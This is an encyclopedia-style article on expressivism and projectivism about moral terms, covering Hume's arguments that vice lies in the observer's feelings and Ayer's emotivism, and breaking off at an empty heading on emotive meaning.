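# Projectivism and expressivism about moral terms

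## What moral words might mean

Projectivism and expressivism are theories in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what people are doing when they judge an act right or wrong. Expressivism is a theory of what moral words mean. According to expressivists, the meaning of "wrong" lies in an attitude that speakers use the word to express, such as disapproval, and "Stealing that money was wrong" does not describe the theft in the way that "Stealing that money took ten minutes" does. Projectivism is a theory of how people come to see acts as wrong. According to projectivists, people read their own feelings into the acts they judge, and then think and talk as if the wrongness had been in the acts all along. Some philosophers hold both theories, which is one reason readers often mistake them for a single view.

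### Four accounts of one sentence

On the surface, "Stealing that money was wrong" works like "The cat is brown". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that speakers can turn either sentence into a question, put it after "if", report that Mary believes it, or call it true. A moral realist takes this grammar at face value and holds that the theft has a property, wrongness, whether or not anybody disapproves of it. On this view, the sentence is true if the theft has that property, and to accept the sentence is to believe that it does. The realist has to explain what kind of property this is, how it relates to the ordinary features of the theft (someone took money that belonged to someone else), and how anyone finds out it is there.

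Subjectivists believe there are moral facts, but think they are facts about people. On the simplest version, someone who says a theft was wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. On other versions, she is reporting that her society disapproves, or that everybody does. A diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it that much, and subjectivists think wrongness is more like the price than the carbon. The speaker's claim is true if she, or the group, really does disapprove.

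Error theorists agree with realists about what moral sentences mean, but think that nothing has the moral properties these sentences ascribe. J. L. Mackie, who coined the name in 1977, thought that moral talk commits people to the existence of objective demands on their conduct, and that there are no such demands. On this view, calling a theft wrong is like calling a dog a unicorn. The speaker expresses a real belief, but it is false because no act is wrong, just as no animal is a unicorn. Oddly, an error theorist can therefore accept "Stealing is not wrong" as true. She does not mean that people may steal, because being permitted is also a moral property, and she thinks no act has it.

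Expressivists avoid the realist's questions by denying that the speaker attributes a property to the theft. Early expressivists, the emotivists, said that the speaker expresses a feeling. Later ones proposed less emotional attitudes. Allan Gibbard suggested the acceptance of norms in 1990 and something close to planning in 2003. The early expressivists also denied that the sentence could be true. Many expressivists now accept that people can call it true, in a thin sense in which "It is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing is wrong".

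| View | What the speaker does with the sentence | Can it be true? | What accepting it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Describes a moral fact that does not depend on anyone's attitudes | Yes, if the theft has the property | A belief about the theft |
| Subjectivism | Reports that she, or some group, disapproves | Yes, if she or the group does disapprove | A belief about someone's attitudes |
| Error theory | Claims to describe a moral fact | It aims to be, but never is | A mistaken belief about the theft |
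| Expressivism | Expresses disapproval or a similar attitude | At most in the thin sense | An attitude such as disapproval |

The last column shows whether a view is cognitivist, taking moral judgements to be ordinary beliefs, or non-cognitivist, taking them to be attitudes. The first three views are all cognitivist. Expressivism usually comes with non-cognitivism, but the two are different claims. In *Precis of moral fictionalism*, Kalderon notes that the psychological claim that a moral judgement is not a belief is logically distinct from two claims about language, namely that moral sentences express a state other than belief and that they therefore have no moral subject matter of their own.

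One reason to give up the face-value reading is that someone who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong normally has some inclination not to steal, which is what one would expect if the judgement were itself a kind of disapproval. Another is that people happily take their views about plate tectonics from geologists, but most are uneasy about someone who adopts a moral view because an authority on morals told him to. Neither point settles much, because a realist can say that most people happen to care about avoiding wrongdoing, and that nobody agrees on who the moral experts are.

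*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers 2020) collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of those who answered the question on moral judgement, 69% accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 21% towards non-cognitivism (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*, 2020). A smaller group answered a separate question that offered five theories of morality. Two forms of realism drew 32% and 27%. Constructivism, on which moral facts exist but depend in some way on people's minds, drew 21%, expressivism 11% and error theory 5%. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The gap between the 21% for non-cognitivism and the 11% for expressivism does not show that half of all non-cognitivists reject expressivism, because the two questions had different respondents and different options.

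### Reporting an attitude and expressing one

Subjectivists and expressivists both tie "wrong" to disapproval, but subjectivists think the word reports disapproval, while expressivists think it expresses disapproval without reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives the example of a person who can express dislike of something either by saying that she dislikes it or by booing. A. J. Ayer, the British philosopher who made emotivism famous, used a similar example in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). I can say that I am bored, or I can show it by my tone and gestures while talking about something else.

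"I disapprove of stealing" is a report, so it is false if the speaker does not disapprove. A boo from someone who does not mind stealing is insincere, but it makes no claim that could be false. The two accounts therefore differ over what contradicts a moral claim. Suppose one person says "Tolerance is a virtue" and another answers "You don't approve of it". If subjectivism is right, the second speaker has contradicted the first. On Ayer's account he has not, because the first speaker made no statement about her feelings or anything else.

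Brian (2003), in *Moral Subjectivism*, raises a problem about reported speech for the simple version of subjectivism. In an example similar to Brian's, Anna says "Stealing is wrong", and Ben tells a friend "Anna said that stealing is wrong". Ben is correct. But if "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", then Ben's words should mean that Anna said that *Ben* disapproves of stealing, and she said nothing about Ben. A subjectivist could stipulate that the hidden "I" refers to Anna, but the ordinary word "I" in such a report refers to the person making it.

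Expressivists also need to explain what they mean by "express". "It is ten o'clock already" can express impatience, but the sentence does not mean impatience. Nor can expressing an attitude just be a matter of the attitude causing the words. Joyce, in *Is Moral Projectivism Empirically Tractable?* (2009), observes that an insincere promise still expresses a commitment, although the speaker has none. A convention that speaker and hearer both understand ties the promise to the commitment. On this account, a man who calls a theft wrong and feels nothing has still expressed disapproval, much as a liar expresses a belief he does not hold. But "I disapprove of stealing" also expresses disapproval by convention, so expressivists still need to explain what is special about the way "Stealing is wrong" does it.

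### Where judgements come from and what words mean

Projectivism is an account of what causes moral judgments. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism*, illustrates it with Jane, who sees two youths hurting a cat and hears its howls. She forms beliefs about what the youths intend and what the cat feels. These perceptions and beliefs cause an emotion in her, such as disapproval. She then projects the emotion onto her experience of the scene and judges that what the youths are doing is impermissible. The impermissibility seems to her to belong to the act, but she has not detected it there as she detected the brown of the cat's fur. This account goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century.

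Joyce reduces projectivism to two claims. People experience morality as an objective part of the world, and this experience comes from an emotion or similar attitude rather than from perception. He treats both as empirical claims that could in principle be tested. Neither claim settles what the word "impermissible" means. Jane may well be taken in by her own projection and believe that the act is impermissible, in which case she asserts that belief when she calls the act impermissible. Projectivism is therefore compatible with cognitivism. Expressivism, in turn, doesn't require projectivism, since a word can conventionally express an attitude whatever the speaker's experience was like and whatever produced it.

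| | Expressivism about "wrong" | No expressivism about "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| **Projectivism** | Feelings colour how acts appear, and "wrong" serves to voice attitudes (Blackburn, as philosophers usually classify him) | Feelings colour how acts appear, and people then mistakenly describe acts as having wrongness (Mackie) |
| **No projectivism** | "Wrong" voices plans that people reach by cool deliberation; acts do not appear to have wrongness in them | People detect a wrongness that is really there, and "wrong" describes it (a typical realist) |

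Simon Blackburn, in the top left box, is largely responsible for people treating projectivism and expressivism as one theory. He dislikes the label "non-cognitivist" and has generally preferred "projectivist", although he once conceded that this term was not entirely satisfactory either. Mackie used "objectification" where others say "projection", but Joyce has no doubt that Mackie meant a kind of projectivism.

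The top right box includes views other than error theory. A projectivist could say that "impermissible" refers to an act's power to cause a certain emotion in people who witness it. Hurting the cat has that power over Jane, so her sentence would be true. This view could even count as realism, depending on how independent of human minds one requires moral facts to be. An experiment showing that disgust or anger produces moral judgements would therefore support projectivism but leave the meaning of "wrong" open. Some psychologists add to the confusion by using "emotivism" for the causal claim that emotions generate moral judgements, while philosophers use the word for an early form of expressivism.

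### Direction of fit

Expressivists need a way to tell attitudes from beliefs, and the usual one is direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, illustrate it with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. Beliefs are like the record because they are meant to match the world, while desires and plans are like the list because they are meant to change it. Expressivists group accepting that stealing is wrong with desires and plans.

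Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that someone who thinks racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. So a single state of mind could, without incoherence, be both a belief that racism is wrong and a desire for less of it. The philosopher Michael Smith had argued that no state can have both directions of fit. The notes conclude that, once the two contents are distinguished, his argument rests only on simplicity, since such a double state would explain nothing that a separate belief and desire would not.

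Smith later tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with a definition. Roughly, a belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the road looks wet to the person, whereas a desire for a dry road tends to survive and to move the person to make it dry. Sobel and Copp think that this definition fails for both beliefs and desires. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on hot tarmac and still believes that the road is dry. Sue, a fair-weather football fan, really does want her team to win, but she stops wanting it once the team starts losing. One could say instead that a belief disappears when the person comes to *believe* the opposite, but that defines belief in terms of belief. The objection damages the definition more than the distinction, since Sobel and Copp accept that different standards apply to beliefs and desires. Still, expressivists who rely on direction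 of fit are using a notion that has no generally accepted definition.

### Two senses of "represent"

People often frame the dispute as whether moral words represent anything, but "represent" has two everyday senses. Tree rings represent past rainfall in the sense that they vary with it, since wet years leave wide rings, though nobody designed them to do so. A fuel gauge represents the amount of fuel in the tank in the sense that its function is to indicate it, even when the needle is stuck at half and no longer varies with anything. The philosopher Huw Price has built a theory on a similar contrast.

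Suppose that Jane calls acts wrong mostly when they hurt someone, so a stranger could learn a good deal about who got hurt by listening to her. An expressivist can accept this and still deny that the function of "wrong" is to stand for harm or any other property. Some words may both describe something and express an attitude toward it. Emotivists can say that a speaker who calls a soldier brave attributes fearlessness to him and also expresses approval of him.

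The same ambiguity arises in machine learning. Engineers train some AI systems to maximize a number called a reward signal. In a video game, this number can be the score. Nobody has a score for good moral advice, so engineers train a second system, a reward model, on people's judgements and use its output instead. Does that output represent a moral property of the advice or only the attitudes of the people who judged it, and in which of the two senses?

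## Hume's case of wilful murder

The third book of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) is about morals. In its opening section, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume argued against rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that some acts fit their circumstances and others do not, and that any rational being can discover which, much as it can discover the truths of geometry. Hume replied that people tell vice from virtue by feeling. Both projectivists and expressivists trace their views to this section.

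### Looking for the vice

According to Hume, human understanding can only compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and infer matters of fact, as when someone sees smoke and concludes that there is a fire. If reason discovered vice, vice would therefore have to be either a relation or a matter of fact. Hume tried to rule out each in turn, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lists as the "divide and conquer" argument.

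Hume first considered whether a relation could make a murder vicious. He thought that people can demonstrate only four kinds of relation with certainty: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four also hold between lifeless things, which are never wicked. He imagined an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the oak and kills it. The sapling destroys the tree that produced it, just as a child who murders a parent destroys the person who gave him life. Nobody blames the sapling, so Hume concluded that these relations cannot make the murder vicious.

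An obvious reply is that the murderer chose to kill and the sapling did not. Hume answered that the choice is only the cause of the killing. In his view, a will causes one death and the laws of matter cause the other, but the relation between killer and parent is the same. This answer is too quick, because a murderer knows who his victim is and intends him to die, and nothing like that holds between a sapling and an oak. A rationalist could say that knowingly killing one's parent is the relation that matters. Hume expected someone to add a relation to his list. He said he could not refute it until he knew what it was, but he set two conditions for it. The relation must hold only between acts of the mind and things outside it, and its defender must prove that it necessarily influences every well-disposed mind. Hume thought nobody could meet either condition.

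Hume later gave a better example, ingratitude, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If one person does another a kindness and gets ill will in return, what he gave and what he got stand in a relation of contrariety. The relation is the same if he does harm and gets kindness in return, but then people praise the one who was kind. The reply about the sapling doesn't work here, because both cases involve people with wills. The rationalist can say that the direction matters, but he then has to explain what reason finds wrong with one direction and not the other.

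Hume asked his readers to consider a wilful murder and look for the matter of fact they call vice. However they look at it, he wrote, "you find only certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts". Suppose a man poisons his aunt for her money. An investigator could establish his greed, his plan, the dose, and the aunt's pain and death, but none of these would be the vice. Hume said readers find the vice only when they look into their own breasts and notice a feeling of disapproval towards the act. That feeling is also a matter of fact, but it is in the observer.

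A realist can object that the vice may consist of the facts on the list, as a forest consists of its trees, rather than be a further fact. Hume came close to this objection in the *Enquiry*. He accepted that ingratitude is a combination of circumstances, since ill will is a crime only towards someone who has shown good will. But he thought the combination counts as a crime because it arouses blame in a spectator whose mind works in a certain way. Realists and Humeans can therefore agree on everything in the investigator's list and still disagree about what makes the things on it vicious.

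Hume compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which, according to what he called modern philosophy, are perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects. On this view, a tomato's redness is how its surface looks to creatures with eyes like ours. Hume thought that this discovery about vice and virtue matters greatly for theory but hardly at all for practice, because people's feelings of pleasure and uneasiness guide what they do in any case. Someone who accepts the science of colour can conclude either that tomatoes are not really red or that being red just is having the power to look red to us. Similarly, someone who accepts Hume's comparison can conclude either that no action is really vicious or that being vicious just is having the power to make us disapprove.

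### "Is" and "ought"

Hume closed the section by observing that other writers on morals reason for a while in sentences with "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" in it. He asked them to explain how the new relation expressed by "ought" could follow from others entirely different from it, which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". In the poisoning case, a writer might go from "He killed her" and "He did it for money" to "He ought not to have done it".

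According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took this as the logical rule that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. R. M. Hare called the rule "Hume's Law". Francis Snare pointed out that, on this reading, Hume assumes without argument that no purely factual statement is evaluative. Expressivists can accept the rule easily, since a sentence that states no fact cannot follow from sentences that do. But in that case the rule depends on expressivism, so it gives expressivism no independent support.

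Other readers think Hume meant something narrower. He may have been denying only that strict demonstration leads from "is" to "ought", leaving open whether probable reasoning does. Or he may have meant that nobody could first acquire the idea of vice without feeling disapproval. On this last reading, someone who has disapproved of cruelty before can use facts about how cruelty affects observers to infer that a new poisoning was vicious. Hume often made such inferences himself, which counts against the idea that he wanted to forbid them all.

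### The argument from motivation

Before he sent his readers to look for the vice, Hume had given a shorter argument:

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people feel or do.
3. Therefore, moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume supported the first premise by pointing out that people often act from duty and avoid doing what they think is unjust. If morality had no such influence, nobody would bother to teach it.

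He had two main arguments for the second. One is that reasoning shows what causes what, but knowing that one thing causes another leaves people indifferent unless they care about one of them. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to keep his health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. The other argument, which commentators call the representation argument, is that passions and actions are not copies of anything, so they cannot be true or false. Because reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, passions and actions can neither agree with reason nor be contrary to it.

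A man might sincerely say that cheating on his taxes is wrong and yet cheat without the slightest reluctance. He is no counterexample to the first premise if it means only that moral judgements often influence people. But on that reading the argument fails, because perhaps most people want to avoid doing wrong, and the judgement that cheating is wrong merely tells them what to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hume seems to need the stronger claim that moral judgements move people without the help of any further passion, and that he does not defend it. The tax cheat is a counterexample to this stronger claim unless he doesn't really judge that cheating is wrong. A defender of Hume could say that the man is only repeating what other people call wrong, but she would need some evidence for this besides his lack of reluctance.

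Hume wrote that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He was criticising the rationalists, who thought that moral truths bind every rational mind, including God's. They would have to show a necessary connection between seeing a moral relation and being willing to act on it, and Hume thought that people learn what causes what only from experience. He could reply that the remark is about virtue as rationalists understand it. But using it against them is still awkward for him, because his own argument seems to need a moral judgement that always brings the willingness to act.

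The tax cheat's case is consistent with the claim that reason alone moves nobody, because Hume would predict his indifference if his judgement is an ordinary belief. The problem with the claim is Hume's own view that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause desires and fears. A skater who works out that the ice is thin, for example, becomes afraid. Millican (2020), in *The Relation between Hume's Two Enquiries*, finds a mismatch between this view and Hume's more extreme statements about reason. He also thinks that in the representation argument Hume appears to rely on reflection about the nature of passions to settle a causal question, namely what reason can bring about, and that Hume's principles do not allow this. Hume left the argument out of the *Enquiry*, along with his famous line that reason is the slave of the passions.

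Hume's conclusion also does not follow from his premises as they stand. Studying a map cannot by itself make a hiker turn back, but her belief that the bridge is out can, if she wants to get home. She could still have got that belief from the map. In the same way, a moral judgement could come from reason and influence conduct with the help of a desire. To make his conclusion follow, Hume would have to insist that the judgement needs no such help, and the tax cheat is evidence against that.

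Some commentators defend the argument by reading it more modestly. On their reading, "reason" means the activity of comparing ideas, and Hume is showing that telling vice from virtue is a different activity. But even the original conclusion would not make Hume an expressivist. He thought that some beliefs come directly from the senses, so a judgement that does not come from reason alone may still be a belief.

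### Where the disapproval comes from

Francis Hutcheson had already argued that people become aware of good and evil through a moral sense, by feeling approval and disapproval. Hume went further and explained these feelings by a mechanism he called sympathy, which is close to what people now call empathy. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he compared human minds to strings wound to the same tension, where the motion of one passes to the rest. An observer notices the signs of a passion in someone's face or voice, or sees its usual causes. She forms an idea of the passion, which becomes so lively that she begins to feel the passion herself. Hume said that the sight of bandages and heated irons before a surgical operation would fill him with pity and terror.

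In the poisoning case, an observer who thinks about the aunt's suffering comes to share a little of it. The thought of the nephew's greed and cruelty then makes the observer uneasy, and this uneasiness is disapproval. Hume held that people judge acts only as signs of lasting traits, so the disapproval is directed at the nephew's character more than at the act.

Hume raised an objection to his own theory that moral approval comes from sympathy. If it did, approval should vary as sympathy does. People sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and an Englishman sympathises more with the English than with the Chinese. But he approves equally of the same traits in people of either country.

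Hume answered that people correct for their position. If everyone judged only from their own position, people would constantly contradict each other, and their own earlier judgements whenever their circumstances changed. They therefore adopt "steady and general points of view" and sympathise with those who have dealings with the person they are judging. A master may feel more affection for a loyal servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books. He does not conclude that the servant is more admirable, because he knows that he would love Brutus more if he were as close to Brutus as to the servant.

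The same correction separates moral disapproval from private dislike. Suppose Clara has a bakery and Daniel opens another across the street. He gets up at three, bakes better bread and charges less, and Clara loses customers. His diligence makes her miserable, but only because she is his competitor. To judge his character, she has to set aside her own losses and think about his family, staff and customers. His diligence is good for them, and by sympathy with them she can take some pleasure in it. She then calls it a virtue, even if she still wishes he would move away. Hume similarly observed that people who take the general view do not blame a man for opposing them when his own interests are at stake.

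Now suppose Daniel has been mixing chalk into his flour to save money. Clara loses as many customers as before, and her private dislike may be just as strong, but now the people who eat his bread are worse off too. When she sets aside her own losses, she is still uneasy about his character, and this remaining uneasiness is moral disapproval.

It is less clear whether the correction changes Clara's feelings or only her words. Hume said that experience teaches people a method of correcting their sentiments, or at least of "correcting our language, where the sentiments are more stubborn and ...". If Clara calls Daniel's diligence a virtue but takes no pleasure in it, her judgement cannot be a feeling she has at the time. Hume described a similar case, in which people blame a crime in a history book as much as one that happened nearby a few days ago. He said they mean that they know the old crime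 would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were equally close. That sounds like a belief about feelings. It also explains how someone can make a moral judgement and remain unmoved, which counts against the strong reading of the argument from motivation.

### Nero and Oedipus

In the *Enquiry*, Hume used two famous killings to separate the role of reason from the role of feeling. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, and this ignorance makes him innocent. The emperor Nero knew that he was killing his mother, Agrippina, and according to Hume he knew every other relevant fact too. In Hume's view, people detest Nero because they have a feeling that flattery and a long career of crime had deadened in him, not because they noticed some relation that he missed.

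Hume contrasted this with geometry, where someone studying a triangle works out unknown relations from known ones. Someone judging a killing needs all the relevant facts first. If she does not know whether the dead man attacked first, she must find out before reaching a verdict. Once she knows all the facts, her blame is a new feeling about them, not a further discovery. Hume thought beauty works the same way. Euclid described every property of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because its beauty is an effect the figure has on people who look at it.

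For Hume, moral judgement requires a lot of reasoning first. We use reason to establish what happened and whether a trait or practice tends to help people or harm them. This can be difficult, especially with rules of justice, where a single application may do harm although the general rule does good. But someone who did not care about human happiness could know all this and remain indifferent. The preference for what helps people comes from taste. Hume summarises the difference by saying that reason shows objects as they really are, while taste has a productive power, "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment", and so raises "a new creation".

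Millican thinks that by the end of the *Enquiry* moral judgement depends almost entirely on reason. Sentiment supplies only a preference for what is useful and agreeable over what is not. In his version of the metaphor, we use causal reasoning both to put up the building and to decide where the paint should go.

The comparison with Oedipus will not persuade a realist, who can say that Nero did lack a fact, namely that killing his mother was wrong, or that perhaps he knew this and didn't care. Hume challenged anyone who believes in such a fact to say when it began to exist and which faculty detects it. The question about time is easier than he thought, since a realist can answer that the killing happened at a certain time and its wrongness needs no separate date. The question about the faculty is harder, and realists disagree about the answer.

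### What Hume took "vicious" to mean

Hume explains fairly clearly how people come to blame a murderer, but readers disagree about what he thought people mean when they call the murder vicious. Passages in his work support each of the main readings.

| Reading | What someone does who calls the poisoning vicious | Passage in its favour | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivist | Voices disapproval and states no fact | Blame is "not a speculative proposition or affirmation, but an active feeling or sentiment" | Hume let people correct their language when their feelings do not follow |
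| Subjectivist | Reports her own disapproval | To call an act vicious is to mean that "you have a feeling or sentiment of blame" | Hume thought that people sometimes approve of vices |
| Response-dependent | Attributes to the act, or the trait behind it, a power to arouse disapproval in a suitable spectator | The *Enquiry* defines virtue as whatever gives a spectator the feeling of approval | Hume put the vice in the observer, "not in the object" |
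| Projectivist | Attributes to the act a vice that her own feeling has supplied | Taste gilds or stains objects and raises a new creation | Hume did not explain how a feeling could do this |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Antony Flew, Simon Blackburn, Snare and John Bricke as defenders of the expressivist reading. J. L. Mackie suggested the response-dependent reading in one of his proposals, and Shaw, in *Hume's Moral Sentimentalism*, defends a version that he calls the "power" interpretation. On Rachel Cohon's reading, moral judgements are beliefs that begin in feelings. The observer first has a feeling, which is neither true nor false. She then forms an idea that copies the feeling and represents the act as having the quality she felt, much as she might form a belief about a colour after seeing it.

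The subjectivist can quote Hume's most explicit sentence about meaning. In another passage of the *Treatise*, Hume even said that a character has as much vice or virtue as each person places in it, and that nobody can be mistaken about this. But he did not stick to that view. In the *Enquiry*, he wanted to move the "monkish virtues", such as celibacy, fasting, penance and solitude, to the list of vices, although many people approve of them. Millican explains this by pointing out that Hume defined virtue in two ways, as a trait that spectators approve of and as a trait that is useful or agreeable to its owner or to others. Hume reached the second definition by asking what the traits that people approve of have in common. When people approve of something that doesn't fit the second definition, such as fasting, he followed the second. A strict subjectivist would have to say that a monk who approves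 of fasting speaks truly when he calls it a virtue.

Bohlin describes a tension in Hume, who located wrongness in the observer but also held that virtue and vice exist independently of what a spectator feels about them. The response-dependent reading seems to resolve this tension best, because a trait can have the power to please anyone who takes the general point of view even if a particular observer feels otherwise. It fits less well with Hume's claim that the vice "lies in yourself", because a power to arouse disapproval would belong to the act. The expressivist can still say that the feeling is the essential part of a moral judgement and that any factual content is secondary. Hume may not have had a settled answer, since he was mainly trying to show where moral distinctions come from.

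### Whether Hume was a projectivist

Readers who call Hume a projectivist usually combine the "gilding or staining" passage with one about causation from the first book of the *Treatise*, where he wrote that the mind has "a great propensity to spread itself on external objects". On Hume's account, people who have often seen one billiard ball strike another come to expect the second ball to move, and they mistake this expectation for a necessity in the balls.

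Millican doubts that the two passages belong to one theory. Hume regarded the spreading of necessity as an error that makes people resist his account of causation, but he seems to celebrate the new creation that taste produces. In the paragraph about gilding, he also assigned causal judgements to reason and moral judgements to taste. Millican concedes that this paragraph is the best evidence for projection in Hume, but thinks it may only describe how taste differs from reason. He calls projectivism a "vague and potentially anachronistic" label for Hume's views.

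Barry Stroud accepted the projectivist reading but doubted that Hume could make it work. In *"Gilding or Staining" the World with "Sentiments" and "Phantasms"* (1993), he asked what the mind takes from a feeling and attributes to an object. It cannot be the feeling itself, since nobody thinks a murder feels disgust or a painting feels delight. Boehm develops this into a dilemma in *Hume's "projectivism" explained* (2020). If disapproval is like a pain, which is not about anything, it is hard to see how it could make a murder look vicious. If disapproval already presents the murder as vicious, the appearance is easy to explain, but then viciousness is a property an act could have, which on her reading Hume denied.

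Boehm believes that Hume's account of the passions offers a solution. She also objects that Joyce's two claims, that people experience morality as objective and that this experience comes from an attitude, describe the projectivist's strategy but not the process. This seems right. Experiments on whether feelings cause moral judgements would not explain the process either, since they could confirm that disapproval makes acts seem wrong without showing how.

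In a 2007 book on Hume, Peter Kail distinguishes two senses of "projection". Coventry explains them in her review, *Projection and Realism in Hume's Philosophy*. Feature projection is attributing a feature of one's mind to something else, as people do when they imagine human purposes behind natural events. In explanatory projection, the world seems a certain way to someone because of something in her mind, not because it is that way. Kail finds both in Hume's ethics, but thinks they are compatible with a "mitigated realism". On his reading, pleasure really is valuable, and the moral sentiments respond to real properties of traits, namely how useful and agreeable they are. Daniel's diligence does benefit his customers, and Clara can be right or wrong about that. The projected part is the further thought that such traits are valuable in themselves. This reading fits a remark that projectivist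 readers can easily overlook. *The Nature of Morals Founded on the Human Fabric* notes that Hume opened the *Enquiry* by calling people who deny the reality of morals disingenuous.

Blackburn later started from Hume's account of projected feelings and tried to show how moral judgements could still be open to truth and reason. Millican thinks that Hume's ideas may have been leading towards such a view, but that Hume probably did not hold it, because he introduced the colouring of taste to explain why moral verdicts do not belong to reason.

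## Ayer and Stevenson on calling a theft wrong

Hume divided everything human understanding can discover into relations of ideas and matters of fact, and he found no vice in a murder under either heading. A. J. Ayer applied this division to sentences in *Language, Truth and Logic*, which he finished in 1935. He argued that a sentence that states neither kind of thing has no factual meaning. For example, he claimed that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states exactly what "You stole that money" states. In his view, the word "wrongly" only shows that the speaker disapproves, as a tone of horror or some exclamation marks would.

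### A test for factual meaning

Ayer had studied briefly in Vienna, and he felt closest to the logical positivists there, philosophers who wanted to clear metaphysics out of philosophy. On his test, a sentence states a fact only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Nobody has to be able to make the observation. In 1935 no rocket could carry anyone to the far side of the moon, but people knew what they would have to see there to tell whether it had mountains. The observation need not be conclusive either, since no number of poisonings proves that arsenic is always poisonous. Ayer picked a remark at random from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, about "the Absolute" entering into evolution and progress. He could think of no observation that would count for or against the remark, so he concluded that it stated no fact.

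Suppose a man admits that he took money that belonged to someone else, but denies that he acted wrongly. His accuser points out that the owner was upset and the neighbours are shocked, and the man admits this too. If no further observation would bear on what they still dispute, by Ayer's test they are not disputing a fact. The general claim "Stealing money is wrong" has even less factual content, because it does not state that anyone stole anything. Ayer compared it to writing "Stealing money!!", with exclamation marks that show disapproval by convention. He allowed that "wrong" sometimes has a descriptive use. An anthropologist who says that eating pork is wrong in a certain society may only mean that its members find it repugnant, which she can check.

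The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the positivists needed a theory of this kind. Moral sentences obviously mean something but seem to fail the test, so they looked like a counterexample to it. A critic can reply that this is a reason to reject the test. Ayer thought philosophical claims like his own are true by definition, but a realist does not have to accept his definition of factual meaning. In a 1946 appendix, Ayer admitted that he had wanted to keep his position consistent, but said his account of moral judgements could survive even if the rest of the book was mistaken. He was right about that, but without the test he needs another reason to think that "wrongly" adds no factual content.

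### The open question argument

One could try to pass Ayer's test by defining moral words in terms of things people can observe, such as pleasure or approval. Ayer found such definitions attractive, because they would turn moral claims into ordinary claims of psychology or sociology. He rejected them with a version of an argument that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had published in 1903. Moore's argument against defining "good" as "pleasant" goes like this:

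1. If "good" means "pleasant", then to ask whether something pleasant is good is to ask whether something pleasant is pleasant.
2. Nobody who understands the words can seriously wonder whether something pleasant is pleasant.
3. People who understand the words can seriously wonder whether something pleasant is good. They may wonder this about the pleasure a bully takes in his victim's tears.
4. Therefore, "good" does not mean "pleasant".

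Moore thought the same steps would defeat any other definition. He tried a more complicated one, on which "good" means "what we desire to desire", and found he could still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. He concluded that goodness, like yellow, is a simple quality that nobody can define. The argument also works for other moral words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of asking whether an act that maximises pleasure is right.

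Ayer rejected two subjectivist definitions of "right" because a person can deny them without self-contradiction. "He is a married bachelor" contradicts itself, but "Most people approve of this, and it is not right" does not, so "right" cannot mean "approved of by most people". Nor can it mean "approved of by me", since a man can admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong. Ayer used the same argument against utilitarian definitions, since someone can say without contradiction that it is sometimes wrong to do what would cause the greatest happiness.

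Ayer's case against the second form of subjectivism is a little weaker than he suggests. "Stealing is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it at all" sounds odd, and a subjectivist can say this is because it is a contradiction. Ayer could answer that the speaker expresses disapproval in the first half and denies having it in the second, which is odd but not contradictory.

Ayer and Moore agreed that nobody can define "good" or "wrong", but they disagreed about why. Moore thought that "good" names a special quality, while Ayer thought that these words do not name anything. Ayer objected that people who believe in Moore's quality have to rely on intuition to detect it, and have no way to tell who is right when two people's intuitions conflict.

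### Water and H2O

Many later philosophers have rejected the argument because of cases like water. Before modern chemistry, someone who knew what "water" meant could still wonder whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was. The open question showed at most that "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and two words that differ in meaning can still name the same thing. A realist can similarly say that wrongness is, for example, the property of causing needless suffering, and that people have to discover this by moral inquiry because they cannot learn it from the meaning of "wrong".

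Even as an argument about meaning, it is not conclusive. A child who can pick out circles may wonder whether every point on a circle is equally far from the centre, although this is part of the definition. A correct definition of "good" might be just as hard to recognise.

The argument still shows that nobody can win a moral dispute by appealing to an obvious definition. Someone who denies that all needless suffering is wrong may have a terrible view, but he is not misusing the word. Chemists settled the question about water with experiments that any competent person could accept, whereas people who know a great deal about an act can still ask whether it is wrong. Expressivists explain this difference by saying that no description of an act settles what attitude to take towards it. Realists can say that moral inquiry is harder than chemistry.

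### Emotive meaning

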